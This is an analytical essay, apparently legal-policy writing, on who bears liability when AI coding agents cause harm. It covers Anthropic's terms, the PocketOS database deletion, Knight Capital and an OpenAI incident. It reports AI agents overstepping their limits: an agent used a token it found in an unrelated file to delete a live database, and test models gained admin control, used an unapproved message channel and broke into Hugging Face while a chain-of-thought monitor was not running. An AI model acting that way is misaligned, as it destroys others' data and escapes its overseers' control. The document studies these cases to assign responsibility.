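Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is more sensible than the 13.6% may suggest, because Kunsman checks a few actions he has picked out as dangerous instead of answering hundreds of prompts. Anthropic also enforces part of the advice by having the classifier block software releases to live systems by default. Tesla, in contrast, told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways but let it work on Card Sound Road.

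The weakness of the advice is that the user has to recognise a high-stakes task before it starts. Tidying up branches and asking for read-only access to billing data do not sound high-stakes. Overeager actions are dangerous partly because they turn an ordinary task into something the user did not expect.

The documentation changed along with the default. In August 2026 Anthropic told users on its Claude Code security page that they were responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approving them. By November Anthropic had removed that sentence. It now describes the classifier as a model that "reviews actions instead of you", though its tips for handling untrusted material still include reviewing suggested commands.

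### What the terms of service say

The contracts make the customer responsible for more than the documentation does. People who use Claude Code through an individual plan accept Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which took effect before auto mode existed. Under these terms, the user is responsible for "all Actions", a term that covers what the agent does on her behalf. She uses the service at her own risk and should not rely on an action without independently confirming that it is accurate.

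If she suffers a loss, the terms rule out nearly every kind of damages as far as the law allows. They also cap the total at the greater of $100 and what she paid in the previous six months, so a subscriber who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120.

Companies accept Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* instead. The customer must decide whether the service's output suits its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate". Neither side can claim for lost data or lost profits, and claims for other losses are capped at the previous 12 months' fees. These limits would apply even if Anthropic had been careless, because they cover negligence as well as strict product liability.

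An agent can delete a company's data, as happened to the software company PocketOS, and the loss can be much larger than the fees. Suppose a firm has paid Anthropic $30,000 over the past year. An agent deletes its order records, and the firm loses $250,000 in sales and spends $150,000 on emergency repairs. The terms exclude the lost sales. Even if the repairs count as a direct loss, the firm can claim no more than $30,000 for them.

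The cap was even lower for previews, because Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit liability for trial services to $1,000 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is less. This lower cap therefore applied to business customers who tried auto mode in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic had the least evidence about how well it worked.

There are reasonable arguments for limits like these. Anthropic cannot know whether a folder holds holiday photographs or a company's only customer list, but the user does, and can back up the folder or keep the agent out of it. A company that charges $20 a month also cannot insure every subscriber against losing a business without charging much more or allowing the agent to do much less.

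These arguments justify some limit, but not making the user responsible for confirming every action. She can check a code change after the agent makes it, but she cannot usefully check a deletion afterwards, and auto mode exists so that she does not have to check it before. Anthropic has removed the step at which she could have done what the contract requires, after its own research found that most people did not do it properly.

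The liability cap also stays the same whether the classifier misses 1% of dangerous actions or 50%. Anthropic has other reasons to improve the classifier, since customers who lose data will leave and tell others. But the contract leaves the losses from each miss with people who cannot adjust the classifier. A narrower clause could keep customers responsible for what they asked for and what they let the agent reach, and require Anthropic to pay, up to a higher limit, for actions that the classifier should block under Anthropic's published rules.

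The terms apply only as far as the law permits, and they bind only the people who accept them. If the deleted branch belonged to a client of the programmer's firm, the client could sue Anthropic for more than its liability cap. But if the programmer was using an individual plan, she might still have to pay, because the consumer terms require her to cover Anthropic's losses and legal costs from claims related to her use of the agent's actions.

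## The PocketOS deletion: who bears the loss under ordinary law

Terms of service like Anthropic's leave gaps that ordinary law has to fill when an AI agent's mistake harms someone who never accepted the terms, or when several companies contributed to the mistake and not all of them have contracts with each other. Both happened at a small software company in April 2026.

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to take bookings and payments and to track vehicles. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April, an AI coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a hosting company.

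### Nine seconds

The fullest account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted the next day. He describes these steps:

1. The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's test environment, where mistakes are not supposed to affect customers, and ran into a problem with login details.
2. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a "volume", a virtual disk on Railway's servers.
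3. To do so it needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the job.
4. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but anyone who held it could also delete volumes.
5. The agent sent Railway a single command. Railway did not ask for confirmation, and the disk held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds.

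The backups seemed to be gone too, and the latest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had any record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway had recovered the data by Monday, apparently in full, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

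When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and listed the rules it said it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence because a language model writes such an explanation after the event, and the explanation need not match what produced the action. One of the rules it quoted bans destructive "git" commands, which act on a project's code history, so that rule did not cover deleting a disk at a hosting company. A court would learn more from a log of what the agent had read and run.

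### What each company decided

An asterisk marks what rests on Crane's word alone.

| Company | What it designed or permitted | What it failed to check or prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trained the model that Cursor was running* | The model chose a destructive fix without asking* |
| Cursor | Built the agent and advertised guardrails against destructive commands* | The guardrails did not stop the command* |
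| PocketOS | Left a powerful token where the agent could read it | Did not find out what the token could do*; had no recent backup of its own* |
| Railway | Carried out deletions at once when a program requested them | Did not ask for confirmation or make the token's powers obvious |

Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and that Railway deleted the volume immediately. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested by a program took effect at once, because customers relied on Railway to carry out their scripts' requests without delay. Within days of the accident, Railway extended the 48-hour window to every deletion.

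The two accounts conflict over the token and the backups. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already restrict a token to a single project, but concedes that Railway did not make the right choice obvious. Crane also believed that Railway kept the backups on the same disk as the data. According to Abdelwahab, Railway had disaster copies elsewhere, and the deletion only made the backups look unavailable.

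Railway had some warning. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its support forum, a customer asked for help after losing a disk on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. An employee answered that deletions requested by a program were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. Railway's case is weaker because it knew the command was dangerous, but so is PocketOS's, since it could have read the same documentation.

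Crane does not say whether Cursor was supposed to ask before running commands, or whether anybody was watching. PocketOS has a weaker claim against Cursor if one of its programmers clicked "approve", and a much stronger one if Cursor skipped an approval that PocketOS had asked for. In either case, nobody could have intervened after the agent sent the command. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion.

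### Why nobody can sue the agent

Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers. If all four companies were English and the dispute reached an English court, the judge would have few earlier cases to follow. But the judge could consult a Legal Statement published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics under Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges. The statement explains how existing private law applies when AI causes harm that nobody intended. It does not bind the courts, but Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* predicts that it will be highly influential.

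The taskforce starts from the fact that an AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it or be vicariously liable for it. Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another's legal wrong, as an employer does for a careless employee's, and software cannot commit a legal wrong. PocketOS could be vicariously liable if one of its programmers had carelessly told the agent to delete the disk, but according to Crane, nobody did.

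Non-delegable duties, which an organisation cannot hand to anyone else, offer a partial way round this. The taskforce gives the example of a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool from another company. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the hospital can be liable even though it took every reasonable step, as A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains. The hospital would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. But such duties are rare, according to Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law part 2*, and a company that stores bookings for car rental firms probably does not owe one.

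Most claims would therefore depend on contract or negligence. If two parties have a contract, the taskforce expects it to decide most of what they owe each other. Without one, the injured party usually has to prove negligence, including that the loss was foreseeable.

### Who was careless

Railway looks the most exposed on whether it took reasonable care. It already considered a 48-hour delay sensible for people clicking a button, and it encouraged customers to connect AI agents to its service, so it can't easily argue that programs didn't need the delay. It could reply that instant deletion was a documented feature that customers wanted, and that it had received a valid token. That reply was stronger before coding agents became common, because a person who writes a deletion script usually knows what it will delete, whereas an agent may be acting on a mistaken guess.

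PocketOS was careless too, if less obviously. Without knowing what the token allowed, it stored it in a file the agent could open, and it relied on Railway for recent backups. The taskforce says a court may reduce a commercial user's compensation if, for instance, the user ignored instructions or failed to step in when errors first appeared. Lawyers call this contributory negligence, which can reduce a claim but never eliminate it.

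Under English law, PocketOS could normally collect whatever remained of its claim from any one of the companies that wrongfully caused the loss. That company would then have to pursue the others for their shares. In Florida, by contrast, Tesla owed only its own third of the compensation.

Whittaker, one of the experts the taskforce consulted, reports in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the taskforce considers the developer of a narrowly targeted application likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. It considers the developer of a general-purpose model mostly unlikely to be liable for uses that the developer could not foresee or that others had not tested enough. Cursor is much closer to the first description, because it built a product for writing software and gave it the means to run commands. The distinction does not settle whether Cursor or Anthropic is liable.

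Anthropic fits the second description less well than one might expect. Writing software is a main use of its models, so it could hardly call this use unforeseeable. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce as saying that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI system's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". A lot depends on how broadly one defines the kind of act. Nobody could have predicted that this agent would find this token that Friday, but Anthropic had reported a month earlier that its own employees' agents had deleted shared work and tried to restructure a live database.

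Anthropic could still argue that it took reasonable care. It did not choose where PocketOS kept its tokens or which commands Cursor would run without approval, and no one knows how to train a model that never makes such a mistake. PocketOS would have to identify a precaution that a careful model developer would have taken and Anthropic did not, and Crane's post contains little that would help it do so.

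The taskforce also thinks that a company which has sent out updates to deal with risks may be more likely to owe its users a duty of care. On its own, that would reward companies for leaving faults unfixed, but A&O Shearman doubt it would do so in practice, because ignoring a known danger risks more accidents and may itself be careless.

### Proving what caused the deletion

The usual test of causation is whether the loss would have happened "but for" the defendant's carelessness. Much of the PocketOS case clearly meets this test. If Railway had delayed the deletion, Crane could have undone it. If the token had covered only web addresses, the agent could not have deleted anything with it. Several companies can each be a "but for" cause of the same loss, so PocketOS's own mistake does not prevent Railway from being one.

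Proof is harder when the alleged carelessness lies in how somebody built the agent or wrote its instructions. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce suggests that experts could run simulations to compare different inputs or guardrails. Suppose they run PocketOS's job 1,000 times with the original agent and 1,000 times with one more safeguard. The original agent deletes the disk 30 times, and the agent with the safeguard deletes it 12 times. The safeguard would have prevented 18 of the 30 deletions, or 60%, so it would more likely than not have prevented the one at PocketOS. If the safeguard reduced the deletions only to 20, it would have prevented a third of them, and PocketOS would lose on this point.

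That result is strange because a safeguard that prevents a third of deletions is well worth having, yet no company that lost data without it could prove that the safeguard would have prevented its own loss. The calculation also assumes that the safeguard never causes a deletion and that the experts can still run the same version of the model when the case comes to trial.

English courts can help claimants who cannot prove exactly what happened. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) describes a principle of "claimant benevolence". If an application developer should have kept certain records and did not, a judge may view the claimant's evidence generously and the developer's critically. In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords went further and held that it could be enough for a defendant to have materially increased the risk of injury. But courts have not applied that rule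 outside personal injury, so it would probably not help a company that had lost data.

A defendant might also argue that the agent's own decision broke the causal link between the company's carelessness and the loss. The taskforce compares autonomous AI with a child. If an adult carelessly leaves something dangerous within a child's reach, what the child does with it usually does not excuse the adult, even if the child acted deliberately. The comparison fits this case fairly well, because the token was left in an open file within the agent's reach.

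### Several agents

Only one agent worked on PocketOS's job. Fault is harder to trace when several companies' agents give each other instructions. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that no company in an AI supply chain can see all of it. A claimant might need activity logs and testing documents from each supplier. If one supplier kept no log, nobody may be able to tell whether its agent sent a bad instruction or received one.

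Even with complete logs, it may be that no supplier caused the loss under the "but for" test. Suppose a company protects its database with three checking agents, each from a different supplier, and a deletion goes ahead if at least two of them approve it. If all three wrongly approve, the deletion would still have happened without any single supplier's mistake, because the other two approvals were enough.

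Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes a principle that fits this case. If several parties have each broken a duty of care and contributed to the same harm, a court can hold a party liable for having "materially contributed to the damage", even if its contribution was neither necessary nor sufficient to cause it. English courts already do this in some industrial disease and medical cases, and the taskforce sees no reason in principle why they could not do so for AI.

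The claimant would still have to prove that each supplier was careless, because an agent's mistake does not establish that by itself. Each agent might have worked well alone, and the trouble might have arisen from how they responded to each other. In that case, the company that connected them is the most promising defendant, but only if it could have found the problem by testing. The taskforce concedes that groups of agents can behave unpredictably, and that courts may struggle to hold providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless the law of negligence develops.

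### Why lost data is harder to recover than a broken leg

PocketOS's customers lost bookings and working time, and English negligence law generally does not cover purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not follow from an injury or from damage to the claimant's own property. If the agent had broken somebody's leg, the injured person could claim for lost wages as well as for the injury.

In the leading case, Spartan Steel v Martin, from the early 1970s, contractors digging up a road cut the power cable to a steel factory. The court awarded the factory £368 for metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It refused £1,767 for the profit on four more batches that the factory could not melt while the power was off. Judges worry that one careless act can cause financial losses to a great many people. A power cut can close every shop in a district,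 and a fault in a popular coding agent could disrupt thousands of companies and their customers.

The main exceptions arise where a company has taken on responsibility for a particular customer's financial interests. PocketOS might argue that Railway did this by promising to keep its data safe. It might also argue that deleting data damages property, a point English courts have not clearly settled. A car rental firm would find it harder to sue Railway, because the firm was PocketOS's customer and Railway may never have heard of it.

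Strict liability does not help PocketOS either. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers only death, injury and damage to private property, and the taskforce thinks it applies to AI only when the AI is part of a physical product such as a robot. PocketOS lost business data because of software, so its claim would meet neither condition. Freshfields quote the taskforce as concluding that where nobody was at fault and no contract provides otherwise, "the risk of harm lies where it falls". In this case, PocketOS and the rental firms bear the loss.

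### How contracts move the loss

Contracts can fill this gap if a company promises to compensate its customers for lost data or income, or widen it if the company limits its liability. Under English law, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury that its negligence causes, but it may limit liability for other losses if the term is reasonable. Contracts can therefore decide who bears most of the losses to PocketOS and its customers, though a small company buying a standard service rarely gets to negotiate the terms.

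Take a booking company like PocketOS with 100 rental firms as customers. Each firm loses £2,000 when the database disappears, or £200,000 in all. The host's contract limits its liability to the £12,000 that the booking company paid it in the past year, and the agent's maker has a similar limit of £5,000. Even if both suppliers were careless and pay up to their limits, most of the loss stays with their customers:

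| Who ends up paying | Booking company owes its customers everything | Booking company limits each claim to £300 |
|---|---|---|
| Host and agent's maker | £17,000 | £17,000 |
| Booking company | £183,000 | £13,000 |
| Rental firms | Nothing | £170,000 |

A&O Shearman calls companies in this position the "squeezed middle". Such companies owe their customers more than they can recover from their suppliers, unless they also limit their own liability and so pass the loss to those customers. The rental firms in the right-hand column had no say in which agent the booking company used or what that agent could delete.

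A rental firm might try to get round the contracts by suing the host directly for negligence. The host's contract with the booking company does not bind the rental firm, but the firm would run into the rule that generally bars negligence claims for purely financial loss. Contracts and this rule together protect distant suppliers well, since contracts limit claims by their customers and the rule blocks claims by almost everyone else.

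### California's bar on blaming the machine

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, added this rule as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. If PocketOS sued Cursor or Anthropic in California, neither could escape liability just by saying that the agent had acted on its own. PocketOS could not use that defence either if the rental firms sued it there.

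The law does not make any of them liable. A claimant still has to prove ordinary negligence or find another legal ground, and section 1714.46 expressly lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability. They may also present evidence of other people's share of the fault, according to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Cursor could argue that Railway's instant deletion caused most of the loss, that nobody could have foreseen an agent searching unrelated files for a token, or that PocketOS should not have left the token there.

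The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted". A defendant may not argue that "the agent did it by itself", but it may make the similar argument that "we could not have foreseen that the agent would do it". A defendant that argues this is likely to face questions about what it had tested and which earlier accidents it knew of. Having to answer those questions makes it more likely to lose than if it could just blame the software.

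The ban may not affect Railway, because Railway did not develop, modify or use the agent. Railway could tell the jury that a customer's agent had sent a valid command. The jury could then assign part of the fault to the agent's maker or PocketOS, but Railway would still have to justify why it carried out the deletion instantly.

### The argument that users can check

A company can also argue in its defense that users know AI makes mistakes and should check its work. A Munich court rejected a version of this argument on 28 May 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked publishers to subscription scams. According to *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026), the court held Google directly liable and granted an interim injunction.

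PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains that German courts had for about two decades treated search engines as intermediaries, liable only after someone notified them of an obvious violation. The Munich judges instead treated the summaries as Google's own content. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that they rejected Google's argument that users were responsible for checking the facts. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats the false claims. It says it will appeal, and argues that its summaries reflect information already on the web.

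The court was right about checking, at least in this case. Millions of strangers read the summaries, and the publishers could not make them click through to the sources. PocketOS's customers were in a similar position. A rental firm could not inspect the agent's commands, so telling the firm that somebody at PocketOS could have done so would be no answer.

PocketOS is more like the person using the search engine. It chose the agent and could have restricted the agent's access, so the ruling helps it much less. The case also concerned false statements, which the judges ordered Google to stop making. They did not award compensation for lost business, which is what PocketOS would want.

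An English court might agree with only part of the Munich ruling. The taskforce thinks that if a company deliberately uses AI to publish statements to the public in the course of its business, it is likely to count as their publisher and so may be liable for defamation. But in a claim for negligent misstatement, a provider is less likely to be responsible for the accuracy of its output if it clearly labels that output as AI-generated and says that nobody has reviewed it. A warning label can therefore protect the company more against a claim by a reader who relied on the answer than against a claim by someone the answer defamed.

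### Treating the deployer like an employer

Because ordinary negligence law leaves so many victims to bear their own losses, there is a case for a stricter rule. One option is to hold a company liable for its AI agent as if the agent were an employee. If a junior programmer at PocketOS had found the token, guessed that the disk was only for testing and deleted it, PocketOS would have been liable for the programmer's carelessness. Its customers should not be worse off because it gave the job to software instead.

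Most of the reasons for making employers pay for harm their employees cause also apply to a company that deploys an AI agent. The company profits from the agent's work and decides what it may touch. It knows which data are valuable, and it can keep copies and buy insurance. Victims can easily identify the company, whereas they may never have heard of the model's developer. If the company always pays, it also has a reason to demand better terms and safer products from its suppliers.

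Under the rule, an employer pays only for an employee's wrongs, so courts would need to decide what counts as a wrong by an agent. They could ask whether a competent person who did the same thing would have been careless. That test works for the PocketOS deletion, but it is harder to apply to mistakes that no person would make.

A more serious objection is that PocketOS did not really have an employer's control. An employer can train or dismiss a careless programmer, but PocketOS could not retrain Claude or read Cursor's code. Crane says he was paying for the best model available and had given it explicit safety rules. In some ways Cursor is more like a temp agency, since it selected the worker and wrote its standing instructions. The rule would also leave small companies with losses that their suppliers' contracts prevent them from recovering.

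### Treating the agent as a product

The alternative is to make the developer liable for a defective agent, as a car manufacturer is for defective brakes. Like makers of medical software, the developer can find and correct faults more easily than its customers can. It can also spread the cost of accidents over everyone who uses the product, so that no small business bears a ruinous loss alone. Customers would not have to prove carelessness, which would mean arguing about training methods and tests that only the developer fully understands.

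The European Union has extended strict product liability to software. In England the Law Commission, the official body that advises on law reform, has said it will review whether the 1987 Act should cover pure software.

Developers can argue that it is hard to tell when an agent is defective. Deleting a disk is the right action in many projects, and an agent that always refused would be of little use, whereas brakes that do not stop a car are always defective. The argument for the caps in Anthropic's terms also applies here, since a developer cannot know how valuable a customer's data are. If it had to pay for all such losses, it would charge careful customers for the mistakes of those who leave powerful tokens unsecured.

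A court could avoid part of this difficulty by holding the company to its own promises. Crane says Cursor advertised guardrails that stop commands from destroying live systems. If it did, an agent that destroys a live system with the guardrails switched on does not work as advertised. This standard would be fairer than requiring an agent never to make a mistake. It would also tempt companies to promise less, but they would then have to sell an agent without claiming that it is safe near live data.

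"Developer" is also ambiguous here, because Anthropic trained the model and Cursor turned it into an agent. It would be reasonable to make Cursor answer to the customer first. Cursor decided which commands the model could run, and it is in a much better position than PocketOS to negotiate with Anthropic over the rest.

### When reasonable care is not enough

The strict rules can make someone liable for an accident that happens even though everyone took reasonable care. Even an improved negligence law could not do this. Mandagere reports the taskforce's view that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure difficult to predict. As agents do more without supervision, such failures could account for a growing share of the harm.

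Suppose an agent's mistakes cost its users £2 million a year. The developer could halve that loss with extra testing, but this would cost £5 million. A careful company would not spend £5 million to prevent £1 million of harm, so the developer is not negligent, and its users lose £2 million every year without compensation. Under strict liability the developer would still skip the testing, but it would have to pay the £2 million. This would give it a reason to look for a cheaper safeguard, or to raise the price until people stopped using the agent for jobs that are not worth the risk.

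Strict liability has drawbacks. Users who know that the developer will pay may take fewer precautions, although a court could reduce their compensation if they were careless. Small developers might not be able to get insurance. Users, including those who would rather have a cheap agent and keep their own backups, would pay for the compensation through higher prices.

Reasonable care could have prevented the harm from the PocketOS deletion. Railway needed only days to introduce a delay that would have made the deletion harmless. A narrower token would have prevented it, and a separate recent backup would have spared the rental firms most of their trouble. Ordinary negligence is therefore the right test for claims against Railway, and the main obstacles to compensation are the rule against recovering purely financial loss and the limits on liability in contracts. The case for strict liability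 is stronger against the company that trained the model, because it may have done everything a careful developer could do and still have sold a product that will occasionally delete the wrong disk.

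## Knight Capital and OpenAI: warnings before the harm

Four companies could blame one another for the PocketOS deletion, but the stockbroker Knight Capital in 2012 and the AI company OpenAI in 2026 each built, deployed and monitored its own system and employed the people who could stop it. Both firms had warnings before the harm.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its program SMARS split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. On 1 August the New York Stock Exchange started a new scheme for small investors, and Knight had updated SMARS so its customers could take part.

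The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, later investigated. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case, describes how the update failed:

1. SMARS still contained the code for Power Peg, a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the code that counted completed trades and told Power Peg when to stop. It did not test Power Peg again.
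2. The update was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.
3. Knight installed the update in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check.
4. When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., the eighth server received orders with the setting switched on and ran Power Peg. Without a working count, it kept sending new orders long after it had filled the original ones.

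SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

### Ninety-seven emails

At about 8:01 that morning, the missed server caused one of Knight's internal systems to start sending automatic emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". By the time the market opened, 97 had gone to a group of employees, who had had almost an hour and a half to find the fault. Nobody acted on the emails, even to diagnose the problem once the losses began.

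It is hard to blame the people who received Knight's emails, because Knight had not designed the messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them as they arrived. Emailing a group does not make any one member responsible for dealing with the message. An alert needs a particular person who has to look at it within a set time and can stop the system. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses by making these messages part of its monitoring.

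The emails are more striking in hindsight than they would have been at eight in the morning, because a large broker's computers presumably produce many routine error messages. Investigating every one would waste a lot of time, but only Knight could decide which ones deserved attention.

Once trading began, senior staff noticed that something was wrong. Knight's main monitor, PMON, showed them a large volume of shares building up in one account. But PMON displayed trades only after they had happened, fell behind when trading was heavy, and could not stop new orders. It issued no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not show each account's limit, so the person watching had to remember the limits.

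The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to the software that sent orders. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in about a second. An automatic block could have stopped the orders then, before a person could have read the screen and responded.

Knight's engineers then made things worse. While looking for the fault with SMARS still trading, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers started running Power Peg too. Suspecting the newest code was a natural mistake, but Knight had given its staff no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

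### The Market Access Rule

The SEC had already told brokers to prepare for this kind of accident. Its 2010 Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) requires brokers that send orders directly to an exchange to run automatic checks before an order leaves their systems. The checks need to be automatic because nobody could approve trades as fast as SMARS was making them, at roughly 1,500 a second.

| What the rule requires | What Knight had |
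|---|---|
| Automatic blocks on orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits | Limits for some trading groups, but no firm-wide limit that could block orders |
| Automatic blocks on mistaken orders, such as duplicates or orders of an unreasonable price or size | Checks on orders before they reached SMARS, but inadequate checks on what SMARS sent out |
| A written description of the controls | An incomplete and partly inaccurate description |
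| A review of the controls at least once a year | Reviews that did not consider whether SMARS might malfunction |
| A yearly certificate from the chief executive that the controls comply | A certificate with the wrong wording |

The rule also requires these checks to be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, with a limited exception for arrangements between brokers. A broker that lets a hedge fund trade through its connection cannot rely solely on the fund's own software to catch mistakes. The company accountable for the monitor can therefore change it, unlike a programmer who has to accept the consequences of a classifier that only Anthropic can adjust.

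Brokers still choose their own limits, within reason. The choice involves a trade-off, as it did with the threshold of the university's mail filter. A low limit may block genuine customers on a busy day, but a high one lets a fault do more damage before the orders stop. A broker must still write its controls down, and its chief executive must certify them.

### What the chief executive signed

Certification makes a named person answer for a monitor. A chief executive who has signed the certification cannot easily claim later that the controls were somebody else's job, which gives them a reason to ask about the controls before signing.

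In March 2012, less than five months before the accident, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. It should have confirmed that Knight's controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was an honest drafting error and that the chief executive believed the controls complied. It still treated the certificate as a violation, because a firm can have processes without controls that work.

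Better wording would not have saved Knight, because the chief executive would then have signed an untrue statement. Eight senior employees had already signed similar statements, and all believed that Knight complied. The compliance department had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but it had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to set real prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

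Nine people had signed, and nobody had found the gap. Signing gives executives a reason to ask questions, but they also need to know what to ask.

### The penalty

In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, an entry in a database of enforcement cases, lists the other sanctions as a censure, an order not to break the rules again, and a requirement to hire an independent consultant to review the firm's compliance. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

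The fine was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it can't have given the firm much more reason to avoid another accident. It was probably more useful as a message to other brokers. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale advised them to consider whether their own controls and certificates met the rule.

The SEC brought this case against the firm alone. The technician who missed the server did not become a moral crumple zone, because the SEC treated the slip as something Knight should have expected and checked for. The chief executive also paid no penalty under the SEC's order, even though certification had identified that person as answerable. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, by contrast, the person a company nominates to answer for its safety information can go to prison if that information is false.

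Knight bore most of the loss itself, but its trades also moved prices. In 37 stocks, they made up more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones.

### Who saw the warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and copied some private data and code. OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. Together they give most of what is publicly known about who noticed what:

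| Date in 2026 | Warning or event | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unapproved message channel, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the July incident did not know about the channel |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
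| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses it had found |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 11 to 13 July | The models gained access to Hugging Face's production systems | OpenAI did not detect the intrusion |
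| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool raised another alert | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and recognised its own models' part in the attack |

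OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

The accounts differ slightly on two dates. OpenAI's technical report puts its first call to Hugging Face on 17 July, but the programmer Simon Willison puts it on 16 July in his summary of OpenAI's talk at a security conference in August (Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). The report dates the restart of testing to 7 July, while Willison's summary places it after OpenAI had rebuilt the damaged service, which the summary lists under 8 July. In both accounts, OpenAI restarted the tests within about three days of finding the compromise.

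By then, the team in May and the people who investigated the June alert had both seen agents communicating through a channel that OpenAI had not approved. Yet the leaders in charge of the July response did not know the channel existed or understand why it mattered. They fixed the weaknesses in the service and restarted the tests, and within a day or so the agents were communicating and reaching the internet again.

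The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes OpenAI as knowing about the problem in late May. OpenAI distinguishes between what one team saw and what its leaders understood. That distinction may be fair to the leaders as individuals, but it is a poor excuse for the company, which decides how warnings get from its teams to its leaders.

Unlike Knight's emails, the June alert had an owner. Responders investigated it and found the cause, and someone made a decision. They may have been reassured because the test was meant to measure how well models could attack software, so suspicious activity was expected. But tracing an alert to a known test does not show that the test is under control.

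### The monitor that was not running

OpenAI already had a monitor that could probably have helped. It checks a model's reasoning trace, or "chain of thought", for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI used it on many of its training runs and on most of its employees' work with coding agents, but not on these tests.

According to OpenAI, the version of the monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face's systems. This estimate is plausible but flattering, since OpenAI improved the monitor after studying this incident. Even after an alert, the security team might have let the test continue, as their colleagues had on 27 June.

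OpenAI had deliberately run the tests without some of the safeguards its customers get. There is a good reason to remove refusals during such a test, because testers cannot find out how dangerous a model might be if it refuses to attack anything. That reason does not apply to a monitor that only reads and raises alerts, since the monitor would not affect the result unless a person or another program stopped the test.

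Hugging Face detected the attack without OpenAI's help. When OpenAI called on 20 July about the credentials it had found, Hugging Face had already replaced them. OpenAI then disabled the test and cut its research systems' outside connections. It reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of models. But it found and stopped one more version on 29 July, nine days after recognising that its models were involved.

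### What OpenAI accepted and changed

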